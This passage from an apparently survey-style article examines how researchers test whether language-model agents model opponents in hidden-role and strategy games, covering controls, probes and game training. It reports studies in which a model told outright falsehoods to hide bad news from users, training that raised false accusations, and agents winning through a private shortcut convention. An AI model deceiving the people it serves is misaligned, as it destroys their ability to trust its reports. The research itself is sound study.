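This could be a mistake. The software dealt new roles at random for each game, so a player who was good in one game was no more likely to be good in the next. Past games would be useful if the players had different habits, such as always talking too much when evil, but all five were copies of the same model with the same instructions and had no lasting differences apart from their memories. A leader who preferred Alice because of her record was probably responding to her luck in drawing good roles. Bob seems to have seen the problem by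 game 35, when he warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

The difference may also have arisen because Alice and Diana were good more often in games 21 to 50, which would have given the others sound reasons to include them. GPT-5.1 might also tend to pick Alice because her name comes first, which a tester could check in games without memory. With only two players in each group, a quirk of one player could produce much of the gap.

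The same study found that evil players were more patient when the model reasoned for longer. They let an early quest succeed, to gain trust before sabotaging a later one, in 5 of 6 games at medium reasoning effort and 4 of 6 at high. At low effort, they used this tactic in none of 6 games in the same experiment and in 27 of 76 five-player games elsewhere in the study. The difference between low effort and the two higher levels is probably real, but the tactic didn't become steadily more common as effort increased. Whether the tactic counts as teamwork depends on what the second evil player was doing. If both evil players are on a quest, one sabotage card is enough to make it fail, and if both play one, the good side learns that both were there. A tester could score their coordination by counting how often exactly one of them sabotages.

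A better test of reputation would use players that differ, such as models from several companies, or copies of one model, each instructed to play evil roles in a particular way. The tester could swap the players' names halfway through the series. Agents that had learned how each player behaves would at first trust and suspect the wrong players, and their choices should improve again as they noticed the change.

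## Separating a model of other players from learned patterns

Swapping players' names is a control, a change to a test that helps rule out an explanation for its result. Testers need controls because an agent can play well for reasons unrelated to its current opponent.

An agent may play well for four main reasons. It may be following strategy advice from its training data, which includes a lot of writing about poker and Werewolf. It may be reacting to verbal cues, such as a hesitant or defensive tone. It may have a fixed policy that happens to suit its usual opponents. Or it may have inferred a model of its current opponent and be using that model to choose moves.

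| Explanation | Control | Result that would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered strategy advice | Rename the moves and roles, or generate a new game | Play gets much worse |
| Verbal cues | Replace each speech with a plain list of its claims and accusations | Votes get less accurate, although the facts are the same |
| A fixed policy | Change the opponent but keep the rules | The agent plays the same way and scores less |
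| An inferred model of this opponent | Compare the agent with a simple program that models nobody | If the agent scores no more than the program, its score is no evidence of a model |

None of these controls is perfect. A capable model can recognise rock-paper-scissors from its payoffs, even if the moves are renamed. A lower score on a new game may come from misreading the rules. A list of claims leaves out tone, but it may also leave out legitimate evidence, such as a contradiction in how a player tells a story. An agent may also combine methods, for example by following remembered advice in the opening and modelling its opponent later.

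### Two opponents with the same opening

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against two programs, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Both programs play rock for the first ten rounds and send the same confident message before every round. From round 11, one program, the repeater, keeps playing rock. The other, the counterer, plays whatever beats the agent's previous move.

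| What the agent is doing | Against the repeater, from round 11 | Against the counterer, from round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Following remembered advice to mix the three moves evenly | Averages 0 | Averages 0 |
| Reacting to the messages | Plays whatever the messages suggest | Plays the same way, because the messages are the same |
| Always playing paper, because its usual opponents favour rock | Wins every round | Loses every round |
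| Repeating a move that won, and after a loss playing what would have won | Wins every round | Loses and wins alternately |
| Using a model of this opponent | Wins every round | Loses a round or two, then wins every round |

A ten-round match couldn't distinguish the agents in the last three rows, because all three would keep beating rock with paper. Against the counterer, they all lose round 11 by playing paper against scissors. The agent that repeats winning moves switches to rock and wins round 12, then plays rock again and loses to paper. An agent that has understood the counterer switches away from rock right after winning with it because it expects paper next, so the sign to look for is a change of move after a win.

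A better program could imitate this without modelling anyone. If it records which reply has won after each combination of moves, it will eventually win every round. Riemer and colleagues use a simple baseline program that learns its moves in much the same way. A tester can detect such a program by announcing a new rule, such as giving the point to the loser of each round. An agent that knows the counterer's habit can immediately start losing on purpose, but the program has to learn its replies again.

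### Newly generated card games

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) guards against memorisation with a program that generates new two-player betting games. In one game, each player holds three cards from an eight-card deck and can peek at an opponent's card at a 50% risk of losing a chip. Each king in the final hand subtracts three points. A model can't have memorised the solution to a game that didn't exist before, but it can still apply general knowledge of poker, which the researchers regard as part of what they want to measure.

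Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 of these games. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating, at 0.72 chips per game above average, and Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest, at 2.56 below. Games that resembled Kuhn or Leduc poker did not reproduce this ranking any better than other games with similar properties. This is some evidence that the top models did not rely only on learned text about familiar poker games.

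The researchers also rate every game on five scales. One of these, opponent dependence, measures how much the relative value of the available actions changes with the opponent. They calculate it by having simple programs play each other. Because the rating describes the game rather than the model, they test whether a model is good at reading opponents by checking whether it does better in games with high opponent dependence.

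The best models' lead over the weakest shrank in games where reading opponents matters more, which suggests that better opponent reading does not explain the lead. The lead grew in games where the best action depends more on how the rest of the deal unfolds, by 1.89 chips per game between the lowest and highest thirds. Shadarevian and colleagues conclude that reasoning about the opponent "does not yet pay off" in these matches. But each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about whom they were facing, so they had almost nothing from which to infer a particular opponent's habits.

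A further experiment measured how much a correct model of the opponent would help a player. Three language models wrote complete strategy programs for 20 of the games, and other models played against these programs with or without the program's strategy in the prompt. Seeing the strategy improved results by 0.72 chips per game, with an interval of 0.19 to 1.30. For five games, the researchers could also score play from 0 (the worst possible response to the program) to 1 (the best).

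| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are sampling error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the opponent's strategy almost perfectly when they could see it, so any weakness in these games lies in inferring it. They also achieved most of that score without seeing it. A high score against an opponent whose strategy is hidden is therefore poor evidence of opponent modelling, and the last 0.2 to 0.3 is more informative. A tester could have a model play many deals against the same program, with its strategy hidden, and see whether the model's score climbs towards 1. Llama showed no benefit from seeing the strategy, though its margins of error are wide.

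The strongest models also broke even against equilibrium strategies in the 27 games the researchers could solve, and GPT-6 Astra had no better option for 99.1% of its decisions there. This is excellent play, but as in two-player poker, it doesn't require a model of any particular opponent.

An earlier paper, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), uses tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma to argue that the models' play is not memorised. It gives three reasons: the models met situations they could not have seen before, different models had different styles, and their written explanations showed them adapting to opponents. The first two are weak. A model could apply a memorised rule such as tit-for-tat in new situations, and different styles could simply be different fixed policies. The third depends on how far we can trust a model's explanations.

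### A player who wants to look guilty

Mittal added the Jester, who wins by being voted out, to distinguish players who follow verbal cues from those who work out motives. The game has ten players: six villagers, a doctor, two wolves and the Jester. Mittal left out the seer because a reliable check on players' roles would make the cues less important.

GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B each played 20 games, with copies of the same model filling every seat. The Jester won 55% of the 60 games, the village 37% and the wolves 8%. The Jester would win a little under a quarter of games if all votes and night kills were random and the doctor saved nobody, so looking guilty clearly worked.

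Mittal also ran 11 games with GPT-4.1 in which another villager replaced the Jester, and the village won all of them. With the Jester and the same random assignment of roles, the village won 35% of games. Mittal takes this drop as a measure of the reasoning about motives that ordinary Werewolf doesn't test.

However, even a careful village might do no better. If it could always identify the three suspicious players but couldn't tell the Jester from the wolves, then, leaving aside night kills, it would win only by voting out both wolves before the Jester. That would happen by chance in 33% of games.

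The wolves' votes are better evidence, because a wolf knows who its partner is. Any other suspicious player must be the Jester or an innocent villager, and voting out the Jester loses the game immediately. The prompts warned players about this, but GPT-4.1's wolves still voted for the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games. If that figure counts games in which either wolf did so, random votes against players other than their partner would produce about 27%. GPT-4.1's wolves therefore tended to vote for the most suspicious player when they should have protected that player. The figures for DeepSeek (20–30%) and Llama (30–40%) are close to chance, so they don't show the same tendency.

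Mittal then had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts and guess everybody's role. It labelled the Jester correctly 25.1% of the time. Mittal compares this with the 25% expected from guessing evenly among four roles, and concludes that the transcripts contain no signal separating the Jester from a wolf. But only one player in ten is the Jester. A judge who knew this and assigned roles at random would label the Jester correctly about 10% of the time, so the transcripts may contain a weak signal.

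These models are from 2025 or earlier, and most of the conditions had only ten games, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The design is still useful because it makes a player who relies on cues vote differently from one who considers motives. Testers could also compare agents with a program that only counts cues. One team in *MINDGAMES* built something similar for Secret Mafia, using lists of accusing and supportive words to help estimate who was in the mafia, and reported competitive results.

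### The same rules with a different opponent

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, combined several controls in a version of rock-paper-scissors. They called the moves J, Q and Z because language models have biases about the usual names. Each player faced three programs for 40 rounds apiece under identical rules. The simplest program didn't reason about the player, the next predicted the player's moves, and the most sophisticated also took account of the player's predictions about it. GPT-5 outscored the human participants and adjusted its depth of reasoning to the program it was facing, an adjustment that neither memory of the usual names nor a fixed policy explains.

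The researchers also compared players' choices with formulas for different ways of playing, including one that learns which moves succeed without representing an opponent. This is a good use of a program that doesn't model opponents, because it compares individual choices as well as scores. However, Xie and colleagues warned that a formula may fit a player's choices without describing how the player made them.

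Results from a second game show how easily a tester can wrongly attribute an improvement to opponent modelling. In this game, the inspection game, an employee repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The language model played the employee for 150 rounds against an employer program that adapted to the model's habits. Sohail and colleagues also tried a prompt that required the model to predict the employer's choice before each move.

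| Model | Average payoff, normal prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |

The researchers attribute the gains to better reasoning about the employer's actions. That could be true of GPT-4.1, but the other two models gained almost as much even though their predictions were useless. Across the groups of models and people, those who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. The new prompt may have helped mainly by making the models less repetitive, which helps against an employer that tracks habits.

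A player can adapt to opponents without a language model. In *MINDGAMES*, Team GB reports that a network with 6.8 million parameters won 78.4% of 1,000 games of Colonel Blotto. The network is about a thousandth the size of the small language models in the competition. Language models helped train it, but it made its decisions without them.

This network does model its opponent. It uses 32 numbers to represent the current opponent, and it was trained specifically to adapt to an opponent's recent play. Its design shows that useful opponent modelling can be tiny and involve no language. To measure how much the opponent representation contributes, a tester could freeze those numbers and replay the same matches. The 78.4% depends on the opponents. In the team's tests against language-model agents, the network won 55.6%.

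The competition's organisers think that many trained agents had learned to exploit the opponents they met in training. RLGaming's team found that its fine-tuned language models had learned to counter particular Blotto allocations and tended to always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. RLGaming's agent still finished third in its division across the three games other than Secret Mafia, so a good rank doesn't rule out overfitting.

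A tester can detect overfitting by changing only the opponent's allocations. An agent that has learned to answer 7, 7 and 6 with 8, 8 and 4 will keep losing if it plays the same allocation against 9, 9 and 2. An agent that models its opponent should recover after a few rounds.

### False-belief stories and the Schelling-point test

In one false-belief story, a character finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman altered the story by making the bag transparent, so that the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered as if the character believed the label, which suggests that it had matched the story to the familiar version and given the usual answer.

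*Understanding Large Language Models* describes two pieces of evidence on the other side. Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Pi and colleagues found that many of the errors models made on Ullman's altered stories came from misunderstanding the physical situation. For example, a model may not infer that somebody can see into a transparent bag. When the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared. Failing an altered story therefore does not necessarily show that a model reasons poorly about beliefs.

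*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaces the stories with a coordination game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word. The solution is a Schelling point, a choice that people can agree on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The expected answer depends on what the players know about each other.

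| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It relates to both professions |
| The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know the partner's profession | Scalpel | The surgeon can rely only on their own profession, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

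The players always know who has which information. Since the same words have three different answers, a model that always chooses the word with the strongest associations can't succeed every time. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word one time in 16.

Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost perfect in the first two conditions. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other models succeeded in only about 20–30% of games, often because the better-informed player didn't account for what its partner didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed, although a prompt to think about the partner's knowledge raised the success rate of many of them to between 10% and 30%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled in this condition without that prompt.

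"Bicycle" is a debatable answer, though. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list could guess that the partner is a surgeon and choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people, so nobody knows how often two people would agree on "bicycle". But in most failures in this condition, a player chose the word for its own profession, which is a mistake whether or not "bicycle" is the best answer.

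Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead also calls for caution because the model generated the ten scenarios and judged the written reasoning, and it may have found its own word associations easier to follow. Each pair was two copies of the same model, so shared associations may also have helped them. The result would be more convincing if it held for scenarios written by people and for pairs of different models.

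### What reasoning traces can add

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it answers, can help a tester choose between explanations by showing which evidence the model mentions and what it expects the opponent to do. If the agent facing the counterer writes "it will now play paper because I just played rock", the tester can check that prediction in the next round. The tester can't check a remark such as "I should consider my opponent's strategy" in this way, because it contains no prediction.

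A model can write about its opponent without gaining anything from it. Shadarevian and colleagues had a language model score 9,778 traces for reasoning about the opponent, private information and planning. More reasoning about private information went with higher winnings in the games where private information mattered most. Planning showed a similar pattern, but reasoning about the opponent did not. These correlations don't show that any kind of reasoning caused the higher winnings, and reasoning about the opponent had little chance to help in these single-deal matches.

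The traces in the Schelling-point test were more useful because the researchers could compare them with known facts. Weaker models often described their partner's knowledge incorrectly, for example by assuming that the partner knew something only the model itself had been told. Other traces described both players' knowledge correctly, yet the players still chose different words. A tester can use the traces to separate these two failures, which a score alone would combine.

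A researcher can test whether a reasoning trace affects an agent's move by editing the trace. If changing "it will play paper" to "it will play rock" changes the move, the written prediction affects the agent's choice at that point. If the move stays the same, the model may have chosen it in some other way and written the explanation to fit.

### What probes can add

Probes, which estimate something from a model's internal activity, can find information that the model doesn't state. Sobotka and colleagues used probes in repeated two-action games, a larger version of Kuhn poker, and The Chameleon. The probes were more accurate than the model's stated answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a different method.

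A probe may succeed by doing the inference itself rather than reading it from the language model. To check this, the researchers trained equally simple predictors on the raw information in the prompt. Such a predictor did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often an opponent chose each action, which requires only counting. It did little better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the language model must have done some of that inference. The general pattern held when the researchers recast The Chameleon as a game about a corporate spy.

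Some probes can succeed even if the model infers nothing about the opponent. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a probe to tell whether the opponent in a prompt has repeatedly played the equilibrium action or the other one. The prompt contains this history, so the probe's success shows that the model has kept the information, but not that it predicts what the opponent will do.

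The model may also not use the information a probe finds. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes trained without extra constraints tend to pick out activity patterns that predict the right answer but that the model doesn't rely on. Its experiments concern a small sequence-prediction model and people's birth years, not games, but a probe for an opponent's role could have the same problem.

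Researchers therefore need to change the internal activity and check whether the model's move changes. Sobotka and colleagues found that shifting the activity towards a particular belief had only a weak effect on the model's actions. This suggests that the beliefs their probes found played a limited part in choosing moves, although the intervention may have missed the activity that influences the choice.

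*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a more precise version for board games. The researchers take two boards that differ only in the position of one opposing piece and have different best moves. They copy the model's internal activity as it answers for one board into its processing of the other, then see which board's best move it plays. Without copying, the model played the best move for the board it was shown in 72 of 100 pairs and the best move for the other board in 10. If copying makes it play the other board's best move more often, the copied activity helps determine the move. The same method could compare two Werewolf histories that differ in a single vote.

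*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses both reasoning traces and internal activity to examine how a model processes its opponent's past moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses transcripts of Werewolf games between leading models and has a model make decisions that depend on whether a certain player is the wolf. If the model has a real belief about that player, a single probability that the player is the wolf should account for several of these decisions.

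All of these methods require access to a model's internal activity, which companies usually don't provide for their best models, so most evidence from probes comes from smaller, open models.

### The dispute over genuine modelling

Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers should define functional theory of mind by the problem it solves, not by whether the agent holds an explicit model, because programs with and without one can behave the same way.

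Mittal and Rocca and colleagues put more weight on how an agent gets its answers, because a shortcut that works in a familiar test may fail elsewhere. GPT-4.1 played both versions of Werewolf with the same habits. The village won every two-sided game by voting for the most suspicious player, but the same habit often let the Jester win in the other version. The two-sided results alone would not have revealed this weakness.

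The two positions are closer than they seem. Riemer and colleagues discuss what a program could represent, while Mittal is concerned with what a particular agent learned from limited experience. Two agents can behave identically against every opponent in a test but differently against the next one. If the test adds the Jester, or the counterer from the earlier example, this difference appears in the agents' scores, where Riemer and colleagues' measure would detect it.

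Whether an agent models other players or relies on learned patterns affects how it will behave in cases that nobody has tested. If testers can list the opponents an agent will meet, they learn more by having it play those opponents than by arguing about its internal workings. Otherwise, evidence about the mechanism helps predict what the agent will do. For example, an agent that votes based on other players' tone will probably fail against a calm liar, and one that repeats winning moves will probably fail against a player who counters them.

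Calling an agent's method "pattern matching" doesn't tell us whether the agent models other players. *Understanding Large Language Models* argues that a simple training goal, such as predicting the next word, doesn't limit a model to simple methods. The best way to predict what a character will say may be to keep track of what that character knows. The controls can test whether a particular model does this in a particular game, and the answer may differ between games. For example, GPT-5 adjusted to three unfamiliar opponents in rock-paper-scissors, but that doesn't tell us whether it would recognise a Jester.

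## Checking whether a weak result comes from the model or the setup

An agent can lose a hidden-role game without being bad at reading other players. *MINDGAMES* reports that competitor Team Phoebus first ran GPT-5-mini in Secret Mafia with a minimal prompt and won 15% of its test games. The same model won 70% when one call assessed the situation and a second chose the move. Someone who tested only the first version would have blamed the model for a problem with the setup. The percentages are consistent with 20 games per version, with 3 wins for the first and 14 for the second. At that sample size, the improvement is very unlikely to be luck, although the true gain could be far from 55 percentage points.

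Four faults are common: illegal moves, losing track of the game, reluctance to lie, and a poor prompt. A tester can rule them out in this order:

1. Count the illegal and unreadable moves and sort them by cause. If there are many, fix the output format or offer a menu of legal moves, then replay the games.
2. Quiz the agent on public facts, such as who is alive and who voted for whom. If it gets them wrong, add a summary written by the game engine that contains facts and no inferences.
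3. For roles that require deception, state in the prompt that lying is a legitimate part of the game, and see whether the results change.
4. Try several prompts, including some with strategy advice, on different games from the ones used for the final score.

The order matters because early faults distort the later checks. An agent that forfeits most of its games leaves too little play to judge, and one that thinks a dead player is alive will reason badly about everyone else. Prompts come last because the tester can always try another one. If the agent still does badly after all four checks, the tester can supply the correct belief, as Xie and colleagues did in hide-and-seek, to find out whether the agent fails at inferring that belief or at acting on it.

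### Illegal moves and forgotten facts

Illegal moves can almost completely hide an agent's skill. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, agents played full matches of a board game and lost a game immediately if they made an illegal or unreadable move. An untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B forfeited 121 of its 160 games this way. After training on single moves, it forfeited none of its 154 games and made an optimal move 77% of the time. Its rating rose from 1287 to 1525, but it is unknown how much of the rise came from better strategy, because the untrained model finished too few games for the researchers to score its moves.

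How to fix an error depends on its cause. In the final stage of MindGames, about 90% of the failures in Colonel Blotto and 80% of those in Secret Mafia were outputs that the engine couldn't read, so they are weak evidence about the agents' strategy. In Codenames, the problem was illegal clues. Team STARS had its model write code to filter them out, but its agent still made errors in 17 of 69 games.

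Other errors came from outdated information. In 45 recorded cases in Secret Mafia, an agent tried to protect a player who was already dead. To address this problem in an agent built on GPT-5-nano, Team RLGaming used software to extract the phase, the living players and the legal targets from the game's messages. The agent's win rate in the team's tests rose from 52% to 62%. It reached 70% when the model also had to write down its beliefs, goals and plans, and 78% when the prompt included advice the software had collected from earlier wins.

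Nearly all of the improvement was on the village side, where wins rose from 16% to 60%, while mafia wins stayed between 88% and 96%. *MINDGAMES* concludes that such additions mainly help players who have to work under uncertainty. That may be right, but a side that already wins 88% of its games can gain at most 12 points. The percentages are consistent with only 25 games per side. If that is the sample size, the village's rise from 4 wins to 15 is convincing, but the change from any single addition could be chance, so we can't tell which one helped most. Some of the collected advice, such as telling villagers to vote with the majority in early rounds to build credibility, can also be followed without modelling the other players.

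### A memory that seemed to make play worse

RLGaming's small-model agent, which used Qwen3-8B, shows how an addition meant to help can mislead a tester. Its memory-and-deduction layer stored what each player said and prompted the model to summarize new statements and write a one-line guess at each player's role. Unlike the belief tracker that Gao and colleagues ran outside the model, this layer depended on the model's own notes.

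| Version of the agent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 21.7% |
| Refined prompt | 25.0% |
| Refined prompt, memory and deduction | 16.7% |
| The same design after training on a stronger model's games | 45.0% |

*MINDGAMES* takes the drop to 16.7% as a sign that untrained models can't use the extra structure. The four figures are consistent with 60 games per version, in which case the drop is five games and could easily be luck. But Team Tungsten's version of Qwen3-8B with a memory also did worse than its simpler version, which makes a real effect more plausible.

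The rise to 45.0% is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. The team trained the model on more than 10,000 examples from games played by gpt-oss-120B, a much larger open model, and did not report a result for the trained model without the memory layer. If the trained model also won 45% of its games without that layer, training would account for the whole rise.

### Reluctance to lie

Several MindGames teams reported that their models were reluctant to tell outright lies as mafia. *MINDGAMES* attributes this to training on human feedback, which favours truthful answers, but doesn't report how often it happened or how many games were lost because of it. The reluctance can't have hurt RLGaming's GPT-5-nano agent much, since every version won at least 88% of its mafia games.

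Models also differ in how willing they are to lie. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 290 conversations in which an assistant had a reason to hide bad news. Before training on games, the model told outright falsehoods in 62% of them. The evil players in Patel's Blood on the Clocktower games also lied readily.

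Counting lies is a poor way to measure deception, because a player can deceive people without saying anything it knows to be false. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on hidden-role games and had another model label its speeches. The share of secret players' speeches that stated a known falsehood fell from 20% to 8%, while the share that accused someone the speaker knew to be innocent rose from 17% to 34%. The secret players' win rate against the training opponent rose from 46% to 74%. False accusations are safer than false factual claims, since other players can check a claim about a vote but can't easily disprove a suspicion.

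The third check therefore has to compare the agent's results rather than its lies. If permission to lie improves its results as mafia but doesn't change its results as a villager, reluctance to lie was probably hurting its play. If the agent lies more and still loses, it may be bad at lying.

### What prompts can add

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested two additions to the prompts of five small models playing the good side in Werewolf. One asked the agent to state its beliefs about hidden roles, and the other asked it to plan how to influence the other players. Together they raised win rates by 3 to 13 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B, adding only the influence planning lowered the win rate from 21% to 12%, while adding both raised it to 34%. This may be because an agent that tries harder to persuade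 others without first working out whom to suspect spreads its mistakes.

He et al. had GPT-5 study records of Qwen3-4B's games and write it a strategy playbook for each game. The best of the prompting methods they tried, this raised the win rate by about 6 points on average across six games. Phoebus gained far more with GPT-5-mini, perhaps because a stronger model can make better use of instructions, but its games, opponents and software were also different.

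### How training on games works

When prompts stop helping, researchers can train the model. He et al. did this with the games Werewolf, Undercover and Insider. In Insider, one player secretly knows the word that the others are trying to find by asking yes-or-no questions. They trained the model first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning.

1. Three stronger models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B, play the games against a range of opponents. The researchers keep only the turns of the winning side, from 292 games.
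2. The small model learns to produce each of those turns when it receives the text that the player saw. This teaches it the format and some good habits.
3. The model then takes one seat in new games. Frozen copies of the model from step 2 are its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B plays the other side.
4. The software deals 36 starting positions and plays each of them eight times.
5. The game engine assigns a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss, with a penalty for unreadable moves.
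6. For each starting position, the software subtracts the average of the eight rewards and divides by their standard deviation. If the model wins two games for a reward of 1 and loses six for −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each win then scores 1.73 and each loss −0.58.
7. The software adjusts the model so that its turns in games with positive scores become more likely and its turns in games with negative scores become less likely. A further penalty keeps the model close to the version from step 2.

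Steps 3 to 7 repeat 180 times, for 51,840 games in total. The weak point is step 7, which gives every turn in a game the same score. If the other players ignore a villager who names the right wolf, the training discourages a good accusation.

Other researchers avoid this by rewarding correct identification of roles. Zhang and colleagues have the agent list its suspects and compare the list with the truth. Suppose players 2, 5 and 7 are wolves and the agent names 2 and 5. Both players it names are wolves, so its precision is 1, but it has found only two of the three wolves, so its recall is 0.67. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 2 × 1 × 0.67/(1 + 0.67), or 0.8. The agent receives this score as its reward whether or not its side wins.

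### Rewarding wins or correct beliefs

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares these rewards in a version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. The researchers used RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, it won less than 20% of its games as crewmates. Reinforcement learning on wins and completed tasks helped, but the crewmates still voted almost at random. A model that had already learned to identify impostors lost that ability when the researchers continued training it this way.

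They then added two more training signals. For listening, crewmates learned to give the true impostor a higher probability after each message. For speaking, a crewmate earned a reward when its message raised the other crewmates' probabilities for the true impostor. If those probabilities added up to 0.9 before a message and 1.3 afterwards, the speaker earned 0.4. With both signals, the crewmates won about twice as often as with reinforcement learning alone. The listening signal accounted for most of the improvement, so these crewmates had mainly lacked the ability to draw conclusions from what they saw and heard.

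The same study shows that agents can achieve a high win rate without that ability. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to say nothing in meetings and vote out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. This strategy won nearly every game in the first round of training, but would fail as soon as the impostor kept quiet too. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate frozen, so that the others couldn't rely on a private convention.

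Zhang and colleagues also found that rewarding wins was unreliable. Their models' results fluctuated across six games. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 and ended at 0.38. In a separate Avalon experiment that kept the model in one role, only the Assassin clearly improved. The Assassin's side can win if the Assassin correctly names Merlin, so rewarding a win was close to rewarding the identification of a role.

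Rewarding identification directly worked much better. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at telling good players from evil ones in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%. That starting point is low, since calling everyone good would be right 60% of the time in a standard five-player game. A clearer sign of better inference comes from Werewolf, where the model's F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. A model that had only learned the answer format, or which roles are common, would have had no reason to improve most when it had more evidence. (One curve in the paper, for DeepSeek-7B in Avalon, is a placeholder for an unfinished run and should be ignored.)

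In full games, Zhang and colleagues rewarded identification and influence, along with events such as voting out an opponent, which is how the good side wins. The good side's win rate in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to at least 95%. They present this as a gain from social skills because winning itself earned no reward, but the experiment doesn't show that rewarding only identification and influence would have been enough.

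He et al. did get large gains from a reward based on wins. Their model had first learned from good games, which may have given it enough sensible play to build on. They also measured progress on fixed starting positions, while the curves in Zhang et al. show rewards during training, which vary more by chance. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered.

### What a gain reveals about latent ability

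An ability is latent if the model already has it but doesn't show it in the test. The table gives He and colleagues' results against Gemma-3-27B. Each figure comes from 360 games and has a margin of error of about five points. The held-out games, which the model never trained on, were Resistance, The Chameleon and Spyfall. In Spyfall, all the players except the spy know a location, and the spy has to hide that it doesn't.

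| Model | Three trained games | Three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With GPT-5's playbook | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B after both stages | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, with no such training | 64.4% | 56.1% |

These gains are weaker evidence of latent ability than a gain from fixing the format or supplying public facts, because those fixes don't tell the model how to read people. The gain from the playbook shows that Qwen3-4B can follow advice, but GPT-5 supplied the strategy. Imitation added 23 points on the games used for training and one point on the others, so it mostly taught the model how to play the training games.

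Reinforcement learning is harder to judge because it may have taught the model something new or made good moves that it already produced occasionally more frequent. Researchers disagree about which usually happens. A tester could give the model from before this training the same position a hundred times and count the good moves. Single votes are unsuitable for this test because a random vote sometimes hits a wolf, but a plan that takes several correct steps would rarely appear by chance.

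The rise on held-out games from 39% to 54.4% is the best evidence of a broader skill, but He et al. chose the stopping point in their best run by looking at the held-out results. With further training, the win rate rose to 85.6% on the trained games but fell to 44.7% on the held-out games. A second run of the same recipe had reached only 38.1% on the held-out games at the same point in training. Ten runs of a lighter recipe, with no choice of stopping point, averaged 45.8%. A gain of about 7 points over the untrained model is therefore a safer estimate than 16, and it applies to games of the same general kind.

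MindGames reports a result that looks more dramatic. In its three-game track, a version of Qwen3-8B trained by Team In2AI ranked above RLGaming's prompted GPT-5 in the division without a size limit. The overall scores are averages of these ratings.

| Game | Trained Qwen3-8B | Prompted GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 44.5 ± 2.2 | 46.0 ± 0.9 |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 39.5 ± 1.6 | 34.9 ± 1.0 |
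| Codenames | 29.9 ± 1.5 | 30.4 ± 1.4 |
| Average | 38.0 | 37.1 |

The small model's overall lead of 0.9 is smaller than its uncertainty of about 1.2, and it came entirely from the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5 was slightly ahead in the other two games. In2AI also entered many variants of its model, and the best of many entries tends to be a lucky one. Still, it's impressive that a model of this size could match GPT-5, a leading model in 2025. In2AI had trained it on these same games against several strong opponents, including GPT-5, so the result shows how much practice can improve a small model, but not that the model would match GPT-5 in a new game.

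The result without training is the relevant one for choosing a model to use as it is, provided the setup passes the four checks. Someone worried about what a determined developer could get out of the model should look at the result after training.

### Wins against one opponent

A win rate against one fixed opponent can mean little, as Qwen3-1.7B's results show. After training, its win rate against Gemma-3-27B was 81% on the games it had trained on, compared with 64% for GPT-5-mini. On held-out games against the same opponent, its win rate was 37%, compared with 56% for GPT-5-mini.

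He and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had not played in training. The table shows win rates for all six games before and after reinforcement learning.

| Side | Against Gemma-3-27B | Against Qwen3.8-27B |
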